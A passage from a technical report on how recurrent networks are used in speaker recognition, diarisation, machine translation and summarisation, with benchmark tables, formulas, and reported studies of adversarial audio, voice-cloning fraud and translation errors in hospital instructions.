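Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors and turns away more customers. The *equal error rate* (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common, here 10%. Wan and colleagues report these results:

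| | Keywords | Any speech |
|---|---|---|
| Units per LSTM layer | 128 | 768 |
| Numbers in the voice vector | 64 | 256 |
| Weights, calculated from the layer sizes | 0.2 million | 4.7 million |
| Training utterances | 151 million | 36 million |
| Speakers in the test | 83,000 | 1,000 |
| EER | 2.38% | 3.55% |

An EER is convenient for comparing systems, but few banks would want to operate at the threshold that produces it. At an EER of 3.55%, about one impostor attempt in 28 succeeds, and the impostors in such a test are other users who aren't imitating anyone. Identification makes the problem worse because every extra candidate adds another chance of a false match. If each candidate had an independent 1% chance of a false match, a stranger compared with 100 stored voices would match at least one of them about 63% of the time.

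Google's first model for recognising speakers regardless of what they say was trained only on US English speakers. In *Fully Supervised Speaker Diarization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested it on English from all regions, including recordings of people far from the microphone, and its equal error rate (EER) was 6.14%. Retraining it with speakers from outside the US, distant recordings and public datasets reduced the rate to 2.03%.

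### What replaced the LSTM

Convolutional networks took over the job of turning a voice into a vector. They apply the same small filters to every short run of neighbouring frames and pool the results over the whole utterance, so they have no hidden state. The best-known design, *ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020), adds attention to the pooling so that the network can give some frames more weight than others.

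Most researchers now compare systems on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports equal error rates (EERs) on VoxCeleb's original test of 8.8% for i-vectors, a statistical method that predates neural networks in this field, and 0.8% for ECAPA-TDNN. Google tested on its own recordings, so its 3.55% can't be compared directly with these figures. The low rates depend on good audio. In *Analysis of Speaker Verification Performance Trade-offs with Neural Audio Codec Transmission* (2025), ECAPA-TDNN's EER rose from 0.86% to 10.29% when the researchers compressed the sound to 1.5 kilobits per second.

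Speaker recognition now also uses transformer encoders, as in *Robust Speaker Recognition with Transformers Using wav2vec 2.0* (2022). By September 2026, *InterBias-SV* (2026), a benchmark for bias in verifying speakers' claimed identities, listed seven speaker encoders, none of them an LSTM.

### Who spoke when

LSTMs stayed in use longer in diarisation. The usual measure is the diarisation error rate (DER), which is the total time in which a system labels silence or noise as speech, misses speech, or assigns speech to the wrong person, divided by the total amount of speech. For an hour of speech, 2 minutes of false speech, 4 minutes of missed speech and 6 minutes assigned to the wrong person give a DER of 20%.

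Zhang and colleagues built a diariser from two recurrent networks. Google's LSTM turned each short segment into a voice vector, and a GRU tracked each speaker. All speakers shared the GRU's parameters, but each had a separate hidden state, which advanced only when that person talked. For every new segment, the model estimated whether the speaker had changed and, if so, to whom. Someone who had taken more turns was more likely to speak again, and there was always some chance of a newcomer. If the turns so far were A, B, A, C and C then stopped, A would have a weight of 2, B a weight of 1 and a newcomer a fixed weight. The model combined these weights with how well the new vector fitted the GRU's prediction for each speaker.

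On a standard set of telephone calls, this gave an error of 7.6%, compared with 8.8% for a conventional method that grouped the same vectors. Both figures count only speech assigned to the wrong person and exclude overlapping speech. Retraining the LSTM on shorter stretches of sound had helped more, cutting the conventional method's error from 11.6% to 8.8%.

Pyannote, an open-source toolkit, is the recurrent diariser in wide use today. Pálka, Han and colleagues (2025) confirm in *VBx for End-to-End Neural and Clustering-based Diarization* that version 3.1 uses bidirectional LSTM layers. PyannoteAI's *Community-1* presents the successor to 3.1, which is better at assigning speech to speakers but no better at detecting speech and overlaps. GitCode's *speaker-diarization-community-1-ascend*, which documents a conversion of the successor for other hardware, still lists four bidirectional LSTM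 layers.

The toolkit processes ten seconds of sound at a time. Its LSTM layers still find the turns in the conversation, assigning each of 589 time steps to one of seven classes: no speaker, one of three local speakers, or two of the three at once. The LSTM no longer recognises the voices. A separate convolutional network turns each local speaker's voice into a vector, and a clustering step identifies which local speakers from different stretches are the same person. According to soniqo.audio's *Pyannote Community-1 Core ML*, the recurrent network has 1.49 million weights and the convolutional one 6.86 million.

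Why it survived is clear from a controlled comparison that includes pyannote's creator, Hervé Bredin, among its authors. Plaquet, Tawara and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Segmentation Model of End-to-End Diarization with Vector Clustering*, tried three kinds of layer behind two front ends, a set of simple sound filters and WavLM, a large pretrained transformer that they trained further for the task. Mamba is a newer recurrent design. The error rates are averages over seven collections of recordings:

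| Layers | Weights | DER with simple filters | DER with WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.3 million | 20.6% | 14.3% |
| Mamba | 8.1 million | 18.6% | 14.5% |
| Conformer | 6.1 million | 18.5% | 14.1% |

The LSTM is small, and its weak memory matters less on short stretches of sound because they contain few speakers to remember. It almost catches up when it takes WavLM's output as its input, probably because WavLM's transformer has already done most of the processing. However, WavLM adds 94 million weights.

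People still use the older, lighter combination. Shchupak (2026) documents in *pyannote.audio* that Praat, a program for phonetics research, contains an adapted copy of the 3.1 pipeline. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses 3.1 to separate speakers in recordings of city council meetings, where an error can credit an official with a resident's words. On far-microphone recordings of business meetings, pyannoteAI reports a DER of 22.7% for 3.1 and 19.9% for its successor.

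pyannote's LSTM processes the sound itself, whereas the LSTM in NVIDIA's Parakeet receives only labels the model has already output. A verifier for RNNs would therefore at least apply to the part of pyannote that processes the sound. But ten seconds of audio involve about 600,000 hidden-state entries across the LSTM's four layers and two directions, and each entry requires three of the gate multiplications that make LSTMs hard to verify. The proof would still not cover the clustering step.

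### Small changes to a recording

Could someone alter a recording slightly, so that listeners notice nothing but the system accepts it as another person? Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018), in *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, tested this on an LSTM system built along the same lines as Google's. They trained it on two public collections of speech, YOHO and NTIMIT, each with two ways of summarising the sound as numbers (mel spectrum and MFCC), and measured how often it accepted impostors:

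| Collection and summary | False acceptances, unaltered | False acceptances, altered |
|---|---|---|
| YOHO, mel spectrum | 1.5% | 69.8% |
| YOHO, MFCC | 4.9% | 94.6% |
| NTIMIT, mel spectrum | 11.0% | 79.2% |
| NTIMIT, MFCC | 1.7% | 82.1% |

The researchers obtained these results with full access to the network they were attacking. Recordings altered to fool one network also fooled another, though less often. False acceptances rose from 12% to 46% when the second network was trained on a different collection of recordings, and from 16% to 46% when it used a different summary of the sound.

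To test whether the changes were audible, the researchers played listeners 50 pairs of altered and unaltered recordings and asked them to match a third sound to one of the two. Listeners were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, both recordings in each pair had been rebuilt from the numerical summaries, so the test doesn't show that an altered recording would pass for an original one. The networks were also weaker than Google's because they were trained on far less speech. Later work, including *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), deals with the harder case where the attacker must play the sound through the air.

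Local robustness fits this threat well. If $x$ is an impostor's recording, $c_k$ the customer's voiceprint and $\tau$ the threshold, the property is

$$S(x', c_k) < \tau \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x.$$

The output is a single number, so a verifier has a simpler output to check than a whole transcript, although it must handle the cosine's division by the vector's length as well as the LSTM's gates. Jacoby and colleagues tested their verifier on speaker-recognition networks, but these were plain RNNs, not LSTMs. Even a successful proof would cover only one recording and one customer, and an attacker could start from a different recording.

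### Cloned voices

Banks now publish warnings about voice cloning, in which a system learns from recordings of a person and then produces new sentences in that person's voice. The American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions grew about twentyfold in 2024. In October 2026 India's state-run Punjab National Bank cautioned its customers about voice cloning, according to IANS's *PNB warns customers against AI voice cloning, deepfake frauds* (2026). U.S. Bank notes that the FBI added a section on AI fraud to its annual Internet Crime Report in 2026.

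These reports mix two kinds of fraud. A clone may deceive a person, such as an employee or a relative, and then no speaker recogniser is involved. McConvey (2026), in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, attributes the theft of €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram to AI impersonation, but the theft is not known to have involved a defeated voice login. Clones can also defeat voice logins. IAPP's *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording* (2023) describes how a reporter got into his own Lloyds Bank account in 2023 with a free AI-generated recording of his voice.

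Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, measured how often cloned voices fool a speaker recogniser. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source systems and tested the clones on an ECAPA-TDNN recogniser. Although its threshold was set with a target of one false acceptance in 10,000 ordinary impostor attempts, the recogniser accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of the clones, depending on the cloning system. The abstract refers to commercial recognisers, but the researchers trained this one themselves on public data, so a bank's system might do better or worse.

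They also tested a separate network for detecting synthetic speech. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on clones from the systems it had learned from and 24.84% on speech from eight other systems. The second test had only 326 recordings, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

A robustness proof would address Kreuk and colleagues' attack but not voice cloning. A clone is a new recording with its own words and timing, so it is not close to the impostor's natural speech or to any particular recording of the customer. It does resemble the customer's voice, and the recogniser's training rewards that resemblance. A proof could even guarantee the wrong result, because a system that is locally robust at a recording it accepts from the real customer must also accept a thief's replay of that recording.

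A better property might be that the recogniser rejects everything a particular cloning system can produce. A verifier would then have to analyse the cloning system as well as the recogniser. The property is false for the three systems that Hong and colleagues tested, and a proof about one cloning system would not cover others.

Hong and colleagues recommend combining voice checks with other kinds of authentication, and American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes banks working on such extra checks. For example, a code sent to the customer's phone gives some protection against both cloned voices and altered recordings, whatever kind of network compares the voices.

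## Does machine translation still depend on recurrent networks?

Google Translate ran on LSTMs from 2016. By June 2020 Google had replaced them with hybrid models, and in December 2025 it began moving the service to Gemini, its family of large language models. Firefox still translates web pages with small hybrid models that contain a recurrent decoder. Good translation therefore no longer depends on RNNs, but they remain useful where a translator must be small and run on an ordinary processor.

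### From one vector to Google's LSTM system

Engineers usually compare translation systems by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output matches a human translation. One counts what share of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the human version ($p_1$ to $p_4$). With $c$ words in the output and $r$ in the human translation,

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\left(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}.$$

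The middle factor lowers the score of an output that is too short. Suppose the human translation is "Do not take more than one tablet a day" and the machine leaves out "not". All eight words in the machine's output match, as do 6 of 7 pairs, 5 of 6 triples and 4 of 5 runs of four. The instruction now means the opposite, yet it scores 77, far above the average of any system described below. BLEU is useful for ranking systems over thousands of sentences, but it is little help in judging whether a particular sentence is safe.

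In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) translated English into French with an LSTM encoder and an LSTM decoder of four layers each. The encoder compressed each sentence into 8,000 numbers, which were the decoder's only information about the English. Feeding in the English words in reverse order raised the BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6. Reversal puts the first English words close to the first French ones, so the training signal passes through fewer steps between them. Combining five such networks raised the score to 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based system, an older type that assembled translations from stored fragments.

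In the same year Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Before writing word $i$, their decoder compares its previous state $s_{i-1}$ with the encoder's state $h_j$ at every source word $j$:

$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The decoder then uses the average of the encoder's states, weighted by $\alpha_{ij}$. With three source words and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the average comes mostly from the first word's state. In English-to-French translation, attention raised BLEU from 17.8 to 26.8 for networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

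Google's 2016 system, GNMT, combined attention with much deeper networks. Its encoder had one bidirectional LSTM layer followed by seven that ran forwards only, and its decoder had eight LSTM layers. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, reported that human raters found on average 60% fewer errors in GNMT's translations of isolated simple sentences than in those from Google's phrase-based service. Baidu and the translation company Systran also adopted recurrent systems that year.

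### A transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder

The transformer overtook GNMT in 2017, but it brought both a new architecture and new training methods. To separate their effects, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) gave an RNN the same advantages in *The Best of Both Worlds*. Their system, RNMT+, had six bidirectional LSTM layers in the encoder and eight forward ones in the decoder. It also used multi-head attention (several attention calculations run in parallel), layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers in each layer on a steady scale) and improved training.

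On English to French, GNMT scored 38.95, the large transformer 40.73, and RNMT+, which is also recurrent, 41.00. Recurrence therefore did not cause most of GNMT's deficit. Removing the parallel attention calculations from RNMT+ lowered its score by 0.6 points, and removing the scaling step made training fail.

The researchers then exchanged encoders and decoders:

| Encoder | Decoder | BLEU, English to French |
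|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Transformer | 40.73 |
| RNMT+ | RNMT+ | 41.00 |
| Transformer | RNMT+ | 41.12 |
| RNMT+ | Transformer | 39.92 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the transformer is better at encoding and the RNN at decoding. The table supports the claim about decoding more firmly. The recurrent decoder scores higher with either encoder, by 0.39 points with the transformer encoder and 1.08 with the recurrent one. The transformer encoder scores 0.81 points higher than the recurrent encoder when the decoder is a transformer, but only 0.12 higher when the decoder is recurrent, and the same model's scores varied by more than 0.12 between evaluations. Chen and colleagues tested these combinations on only one language pair.

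Google built its next production system on this combination. According to Google Research, most of the transformer's gain in quality had come from its encoder, while its decoder was not significantly better than a recurrent one and was much slower. The models Google announced in June 2020 scored on average 5 BLEU points higher than GNMT across more than 100 languages, and 7 points higher for the 50 languages with the least training data. Not all of this gain came from the hybrid architecture. Google had also collected cleaner training text, generated artificial sentence pairs for languages with few real ones, and trained one giant model on all languages so that, for example, German text could improve Yiddish translation. Engineers have since used hybrid models for summarisation too.

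### What Google Translate runs on in 2026

Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost* reports that Google began translating with Gemini in the United States and India, between English and nearly 20 other languages, including Spanish, German, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. An update on 26 February 2026 also uses Gemini, and gives people more explanation of a translation and more control over it (Slator, *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features*, 2026). For live speech, the app uses a separate model, described in Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*. The Google Translate team has also released *TranslateGemma*, a set of open models for 55 languages built on Gemma 3. Gemini and Gemma are transformers, so they have no recurrent hidden state.

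PPC Land's *Google Translate turns 20* (2026) gives Google's figures of more than a billion users and about a trillion words a month, including translations in Search and Google Lens. The service offers about 250 languages, but the first Gemini rollout reached fewer than one in ten of them, so the hybrid models may still handle some of the others. Anyone who cites Google Translate in 2026 as a critical use of RNNs would need evidence about the particular language and feature.

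### A recurrent unit for ordinary processors

Microsoft also used recurrent decoders. Kim, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues (2019), in *From Research to Production and Back*, describe a unit simpler than the LSTM or GRU, which Microsoft Translator was then using in production. They call it the Simpler Simple Recurrent Unit (SSRU), because it simplifies an earlier design called the Simple Recurrent Unit. It replaces self-attention in the decoder, the part that compares each new word with all the words already written. For an input vector $x_t$, it computes

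$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + b_f)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \odot W x_t$$
$$h_t = \alpha \odot \text{LN}(\text{ReLU}(c_t) + x_t) + \beta.$$

The state $c_t$ is a running average, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how quickly old content fades. If one entry of the old state is 2, the gate is 0.9 and the corresponding entry of $W x_t$ is −1, the new entry is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7. LN stands for layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have mean 0 and a standard size. Training adjusts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ along with the weights.

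At each step, an LSTM multiplies the previous hidden state by four matrices and the input by four more. The SSRU multiplies only the input, by two matrices, and updates the old state entry by entry. For vectors of 512 numbers, the LSTM's matrices require about 2.1 million multiplications per word and the SSRU's about 0.5 million. Self-attention needs about 1 million for its four matrices, plus comparisons with every earlier word.

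A graphics card can hide much of this difference because it performs thousands of operations at once. An ordinary processor (CPU) can't, and it also loses time fetching weights from memory. Kim and colleagues therefore made all six decoder layers share one set of weights, small enough that it probably stays in the processor's fast cache. They measured these speeds on a single CPU core, translating English into German 32 sentences at a time:

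| Decoder | BLEU | Words per second |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 28.5 | 227 |
| SSRU | 28.5 | 453 |
| SSRU with shared weights | 28.3 | 533 |
| The same, with 8-bit weights and faster code | 28.2 | 982 |

The SSRU doubled the speed without lowering BLEU, but all these models were trained by *distillation*, in which a small model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. When Kim and colleagues trained models of this size directly on human translations, those with an SSRU did worse than those with other decoders.

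### The models inside Firefox

Firefox translates web pages on the user's device, so the text does not have to go to a company's server. Mozilla's *The Bergamot Translator* identifies the engine as a modified version of Marian, the software that Kim and colleagues developed. Each model translates from one specific language into another.

Several documents together show that these models contain SSRU. Mozilla's *Model Training Guide* offers three sizes of student, "tiny", "base" and "base-memory", whose designs come from Bergamot, a European research project that Mozilla joined. Mozilla's *Training Pipeline*, which has supplied Firefox's models since version 118, lists two papers on fast translation among its foundations, one by Kim and colleagues and the other *Edinburgh's Submissions to the 2020 Machine Translation Efficiency Task* (Bogoychev, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2020). Every student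 in the Edinburgh paper has a transformer encoder and an SSRU decoder.

Edinburgh's Tiny student has 15.7 million weights and takes up 17 MB, and Mozilla's *Training efficient neural network models for Firefox Translations* (2022) also gives those figures for an English–Portuguese model. In *slimt*, a program for running Bergamot's models, the developer jerinphilip writes that the tiny ones have SSRUs in the decoder and that Firefox's translation add-on uses the same models. A conversion of Mozilla's English–French model for phones, *offline_translate model bundles*, is labelled "tiny-ssru".

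Distillation and rounding shrink these models dramatically. For English to Portuguese, Mozilla compares the student with its teacher on one CPU core:

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 192.75 million | 15.7 million |
| Size | 798 MB | 17 MB |
| Time to translate the test set | 631 s | 17.9 s |
| BLEU | 52.5 | 50.7 |

The student has about a twelfth of the weights and stores each in 8 bits instead of 32, which together account for the reduction in size. But averages like these can hide losses. Bogoychev and colleagues divided a test set into sentences first written in English and sentences translated into English from German. Their teacher scored 42.4 on the first group and 42.2 on the second, while one of their students scored 42.5 and 35.6. They suspect the student did worse on the translated sentences because it was trained only on the teacher's translations. As with Google's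 rounded speech recogniser, a proof about the larger model would not carry over to the smaller one.

The recurrent part is very small. Edinburgh's Tiny student has six encoder layers and two decoder layers that share weights, with vectors of 256 numbers. The SSRU's two matrices therefore contain about 131,000 weights, less than 1% of the model. A verifier that handles only RNNs would leave out nearly all of the model, as it would with NVIDIA's Parakeet speech recogniser. Verifying a whole translation would also require analysing two complete models for some language pairs, such as Spanish to Italian, which Firefox translates through English.

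Developers are still building new models of this type. Tether's *TranslatePsy-EuroNano* (2026), from the research arm of the cryptocurrency company, pairs a six-layer transformer encoder with an SSRU decoder for phones and browsers. Tether compared its models with Firefox's and with NLLB-200, a 600-million-weight transformer from Meta, on nine European languages. It used COMET, a score from a neural network trained to predict human ratings, shown here on a scale of 100:

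| System | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 87.8 | 87.5 |
| NLLB-200 | 87.4 | 85.7 |
| Tether's best model | 86.0 | 82.6 |

In a test run by Tether, a competitor, Firefox's small models outperformed NLLB-200, a transformer many times their size. The comparison somewhat favours Firefox's models, since each handles a single pair of languages and NLLB-200 handles about 200 languages. Firefox's models translated 88 sentences a second on a CPU and NLLB-200 only 0.7, but speed is harder to compare because NLLB-200 ran without 8-bit rounding. Rounding and the code optimised for it raised the speed of Tether's own smallest model from 7 to 212 sentences a second.

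### How much the recurrent decoder saves

At AppTek, a language-technology company, researchers set out to make a translator as fast and economical as they could while losing at most a tenth of its quality. Guta, Petrick and Polák (2025), in *The Green KNIGHT*, started with a transformer of 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers. It spent about 95% of its time in the decoder. They then added one change at a time and measured English-to-German translation on eight CPU cores:

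| After each change | BLEU | COMET | Words per second | Energy (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 35.3 | 85.3 | 76 | 596 |
| Keep only the likeliest next word | 34.3 | 85.0 | 629 | 74.3 |
| Calculate in 8 bits | 34.4 | 84.8 | 1,100 | 42.5 |
| Five encoder layers, one decoder layer | 32.8 | 82.2 | 5,200 | 12.3 |
| Narrower decoder | 31.7 | 79.8 | 8,000 | 10.7 |
| LSTM in place of self-attention | 31.4 | 80.5 | 8,700 | 10.6 |
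| Distillation | 32.0 | 81.3 | 8,900 | 10.5 |

The final model is 117 times as fast as the original and uses 98.2% less energy, but its BLEU score is 9% lower. The LSTM contributed little to these gains because the decoder had already shrunk to a single narrow layer when the researchers introduced it, which left little to save. The first change, which stops the system from exploring eight possible translations in parallel, multiplied the speed by 8.3. Removing layers multiplied it by 4.7, and the LSTM by 1.09.

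At first the LSTM barely worked at all, with a BLEU score of 7.6. Its state had no direct access to the source sentence, so the researchers added attention to the encoder's states $H_{enc}$ inside the recurrent step:

$$h_t = h'_t + \text{Attention}(H_{enc}, h'_t)$$

Here $h'_t$ is the LSTM's ordinary output, and the next step receives $h_t$ in its place. An SSRU modified in the same way was equally fast but scored lower on both measures.

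With distillation, a transformer decoder of the same size reached 32.2 BLEU, 80.5 COMET and 8,100 words per second. A fair estimate is therefore that the LSTM is about 10% faster and scores slightly higher on COMET. Kim and colleagues had found a twofold speedup, but their decoders had six layers. Firefox's have two, so its speedup probably lies somewhere in between, and Mozilla could most likely switch to a transformer decoder with a tolerable loss of performance.

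These results come from one training run per system and only automatic scores. On a second English-to-German test with much less training data, Guta and colleagues lost 12% of the BLEU score and missed their target.

### Misspellings and invented translations

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, fed misspelt French, German and Czech to three recurrent translation systems. Some errors were artificial, such as swapped neighbouring letters or a letter replaced by one next to it on the keyboard, and others were mistakes people had made. Both kinds lowered BLEU scores sharply, even where a human reader would have had little trouble. Training on misspelt text helped mainly against the kinds of error it contained, and training on artificial errors did little to help with real ones.

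Local robustness is close to what a user would want here. A property could require the same translation for every version of a sentence with at most one swap of neighbouring letters per word. A sentence of 20 five-letter words has up to 5²⁰ such versions, about 95 trillion, which is too many to test, so a proof would be valuable. But the property needs exceptions, because a swap can turn "from" into "form" or "trial" into "trail", and then the translation should change.

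A fluent translation that has nothing to do with the source is worse than a clumsy one. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Lee, Firat and colleagues (2018) found that they could provoke such output by inserting one word into a sentence that the network had translated well. Several variants of the architecture had this weakness. Adding similarly altered sentences to the training data made the hallucinations much rarer.

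Google found an example in its own service. When someone entered one Telugu letter, pronounced "sh", fourteen times, the LSTM system produced "Shenzhen Shenzhen Shaw International Airport (SSH)". Google Research describes such inventions as a common problem for models with little training data. The hybrid model wrote a row of "sh" instead, and it still had a recurrent decoder, so fixing this case did not require removing recurrence.

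Nobody has a mathematical definition of a faithful translation either, but a limit on output length is easy to state, and researchers have tried to prove that models stay within one. Mozilla uses a statistical test instead. It measures the share of words in a translation that have no counterpart in the source, subtracts the same share for a human translation, and treats a difference of 0.001 or more as a possible cause for concern. This can catch a model that habitually adds words, but because the test averages over many sentences, it doesn't protect a user from a single invented one.

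### Hospital instructions

Patients who leave an emergency department take home written instructions about medicines, warning signs and follow-up visits. Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, ran 100 sets of real instructions through the service. The sets contained 647 sentences:

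| | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate sentences | 92% | 81% |
| Sentences that could cause significant harm | 2% | 8% |

Only a small share of sentences contained potentially harmful errors, but such errors were not rare when counted per patient. The Spanish translations had 15 of these sentences, about one for every seven sets of instructions, and the Chinese translations had 50, about one for every two. These counts are based on judgements about what could happen if a patient followed the text, not on recorded injuries.

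Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, asked speakers of several languages whether translations of common instructions kept their overall meaning:

| Language | Meaning kept |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 94% |
| Tagalog | 90% |
| Korean | 82.5% |
| Chinese | 81.7% |
| Farsi | 67.5% |
| Armenian | 55% |

In one Armenian translation, advice to take ibuprofen for pain became advice to take an "anti-tank missile". In a Chinese one, Coumadin, a blood thinner, was translated as soybeans.

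The networks that produced these errors can only be inferred from dates. Google moved Spanish and Chinese to its LSTM system in late 2016 and announced the hybrid in June 2020, so Khoong and colleagues very probably tested the LSTMs. Taira and colleagues may have tested either system, but both had recurrent decoders. This does not show that recurrence caused the errors. The same service produced very different results for Spanish and Armenian, which suggests that the amount of training text is a more likely explanation. The figures also do not apply to Google Translate in 2026, at least for Spanish and Chinese, which were among the first languages to move to Gemini.

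A proof of local robustness would not have prevented the error in the sentence about ibuprofen, because nobody had tampered with that sentence. A qualified translator reviewing the text before it reached patients would have noticed the error, and a US rule now requires such review for critical medical documents.

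## What do recurrent networks do in summarisation, and what do they get wrong?

A summary, unlike a translation, has to leave out most of its source. An *extractive* summariser copies selected sentences, while an *abstractive* one writes new sentences, as people usually do. RNNs made abstractive summaries practical from about 2016, and in 2022 Google put models with a recurrent decoder into Docs and Chat. The main fault of such systems, which transformers share, is that they write fluent statements that the source does not support.

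### From copying sentences to writing them

Copying text from the source is less likely to introduce errors than writing new text. *FEQA* (2020), which proposes a way to measure faithfulness, describes extractive summarisers as largely faithful and reports that errors become more frequent as summaries share fewer words with the source. But copying whole sentences cannot shorten a long sentence into a headline.

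Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015), in *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, trained a network to write headlines from the opening sentences of about 4 million news articles. Given a sentence reporting that the Russian defence minister had called for "the creation of a joint front for combating global terrorism", it wrote "russia calls for joint front against terrorism". The network used attention but was not recurrent. Its decoder was a feed-forward network that took in a fixed number of preceding words.

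Researchers soon replaced that decoder with an RNN. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, made the encoder recurrent too, using GRUs in a design borrowed from translation. A decoder can only write words from a fixed vocabulary, which leaves out many names, a problem that is especially common in news. Nallapati and colleagues therefore added a switch that lets the decoder, at each step, either write a word from its vocabulary or point to a word in the source and copy it.

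### The pointer-generator

See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, replaced the either-or switch with a mixture. Their pointer-generator has an LSTM encoder and decoder. At each step it computes a generation probability $g$ between 0 and 1, and gives each word $w$ the probability

$$P(w) = g\,V(w) + (1 - g)\,A(w).$$

Here $V(w)$ is the probability of writing $w$ from the vocabulary, and $A(w)$ is the sum of the attention $a_i$ over every position $i$ in the source where $w$ occurs.

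Suppose the generation probability is 0.4 and the name "Buhari" is outside the vocabulary but receives attention of 0.5. Its probability is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the word "president" has a vocabulary probability of 0.5 and attention of 0.1, its probability is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. "Buhari" is therefore the more probable word, although the decoder could not have produced it from its vocabulary alone. The mechanism adds only 1,153 weights to a network of 21.5 million.

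Recurrent summarisers also tended to repeat themselves. See and colleagues reduced this with a *coverage* vector, which adds up the attention that each source word has received so far:

$$c_i^t = \sum_{t'=0}^{t-1} a_i^{t'}, \qquad \text{penalty}_t = \sum_i \min(a_i^t,\, c_i^t)$$

The decoder uses coverage when computing its next attention weights, and training adds the penalty to the loss. If the attention on three source words is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 at both the first and second steps, the penalty at the second step is 1. If the attention instead moves to the second word (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the penalty is 0.3. About two hours of extra training with the penalty almost eliminated repetition. Without it, giving the decoder the coverage vector made no noticeable difference.

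Researchers usually score summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human summary. If $P$ is the share of the machine's words that also occur in the human summary, and $R$ is the share of the human's words that occur in the machine's, then

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = 100 \cdot \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. These are the results on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail:

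| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder and decoder with attention | 31.3 | 11.8 |
| Pointer-generator | 36.4 | 15.7 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 39.5 | 17.3 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.3 | 17.7 |

Copying the first three sentences of the article scored highest on ROUGE, partly because news articles put the most important information first. ROUGE also penalises rewording. See and colleagues point out that "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be a valid summary of one CNN article but would score 0, because it shares no words with the human version. Their own network copied whole sentences from the article 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human summaries.

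A network can copy the right words and still write a false sentence. In one article, Nigeria's newly elected president, Muhammadu Buhari, planned to fight corruption in the country and to curb violence in its northeast. The network without copying could not write his name, and wrote that his administration was confident it could "destabilize nigeria's economy". The pointer-generator got the name right but wrote that he would "aggressively fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". See and colleagues regard this summary as free of fabrications, but it joins the beginning of one statement to the end of another. The version with coverage avoided the mistake.

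### Statements the source does not support

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Faithful to the Original*, used a GRU encoder and decoder with attention to generate headlines for 100 news sentences, then compared each headline with its sentence. They judged 68 headlines faithful and 27 false, and could not classify the other five.

One sentence reported that the return of Bosnian Muslims to their homes had been postponed after the UN refugee agency pulled out of the first joint scheme to return refugees. The network wrote a headline in which the agency pulled out of Bosnia and the Muslims, rather than their return, were postponed. Four of the headline's nine words appear in the five-word human headline, so $P$ is 4/9, $R$ is 4/5 and the ROUGE-1 score is 57. The network averaged 34 on the full test set, so a developer who relied on ROUGE would have counted this headline among the better ones.

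Cao and colleagues then used existing language tools to extract short factual statements from each source sentence, such as "repatriation was postponed friday". A second GRU encoder processed these statements, and the decoder drew on both encoders. The number of false headlines fell from 27 to 6. The sample was small and the researchers classified the headlines themselves, but the drop is large, and the new model was still a recurrent network.

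Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, compared several architectures on a harder task, summarising a whole BBC article in one sentence. Trained annotators examined summaries of 500 articles. The table counts a summary only if all three annotators marked at least one of the same words as unsupported:

| Writer of the summary | Misrepresents the article | Adds something not in it | Either |
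|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator (RNN) | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
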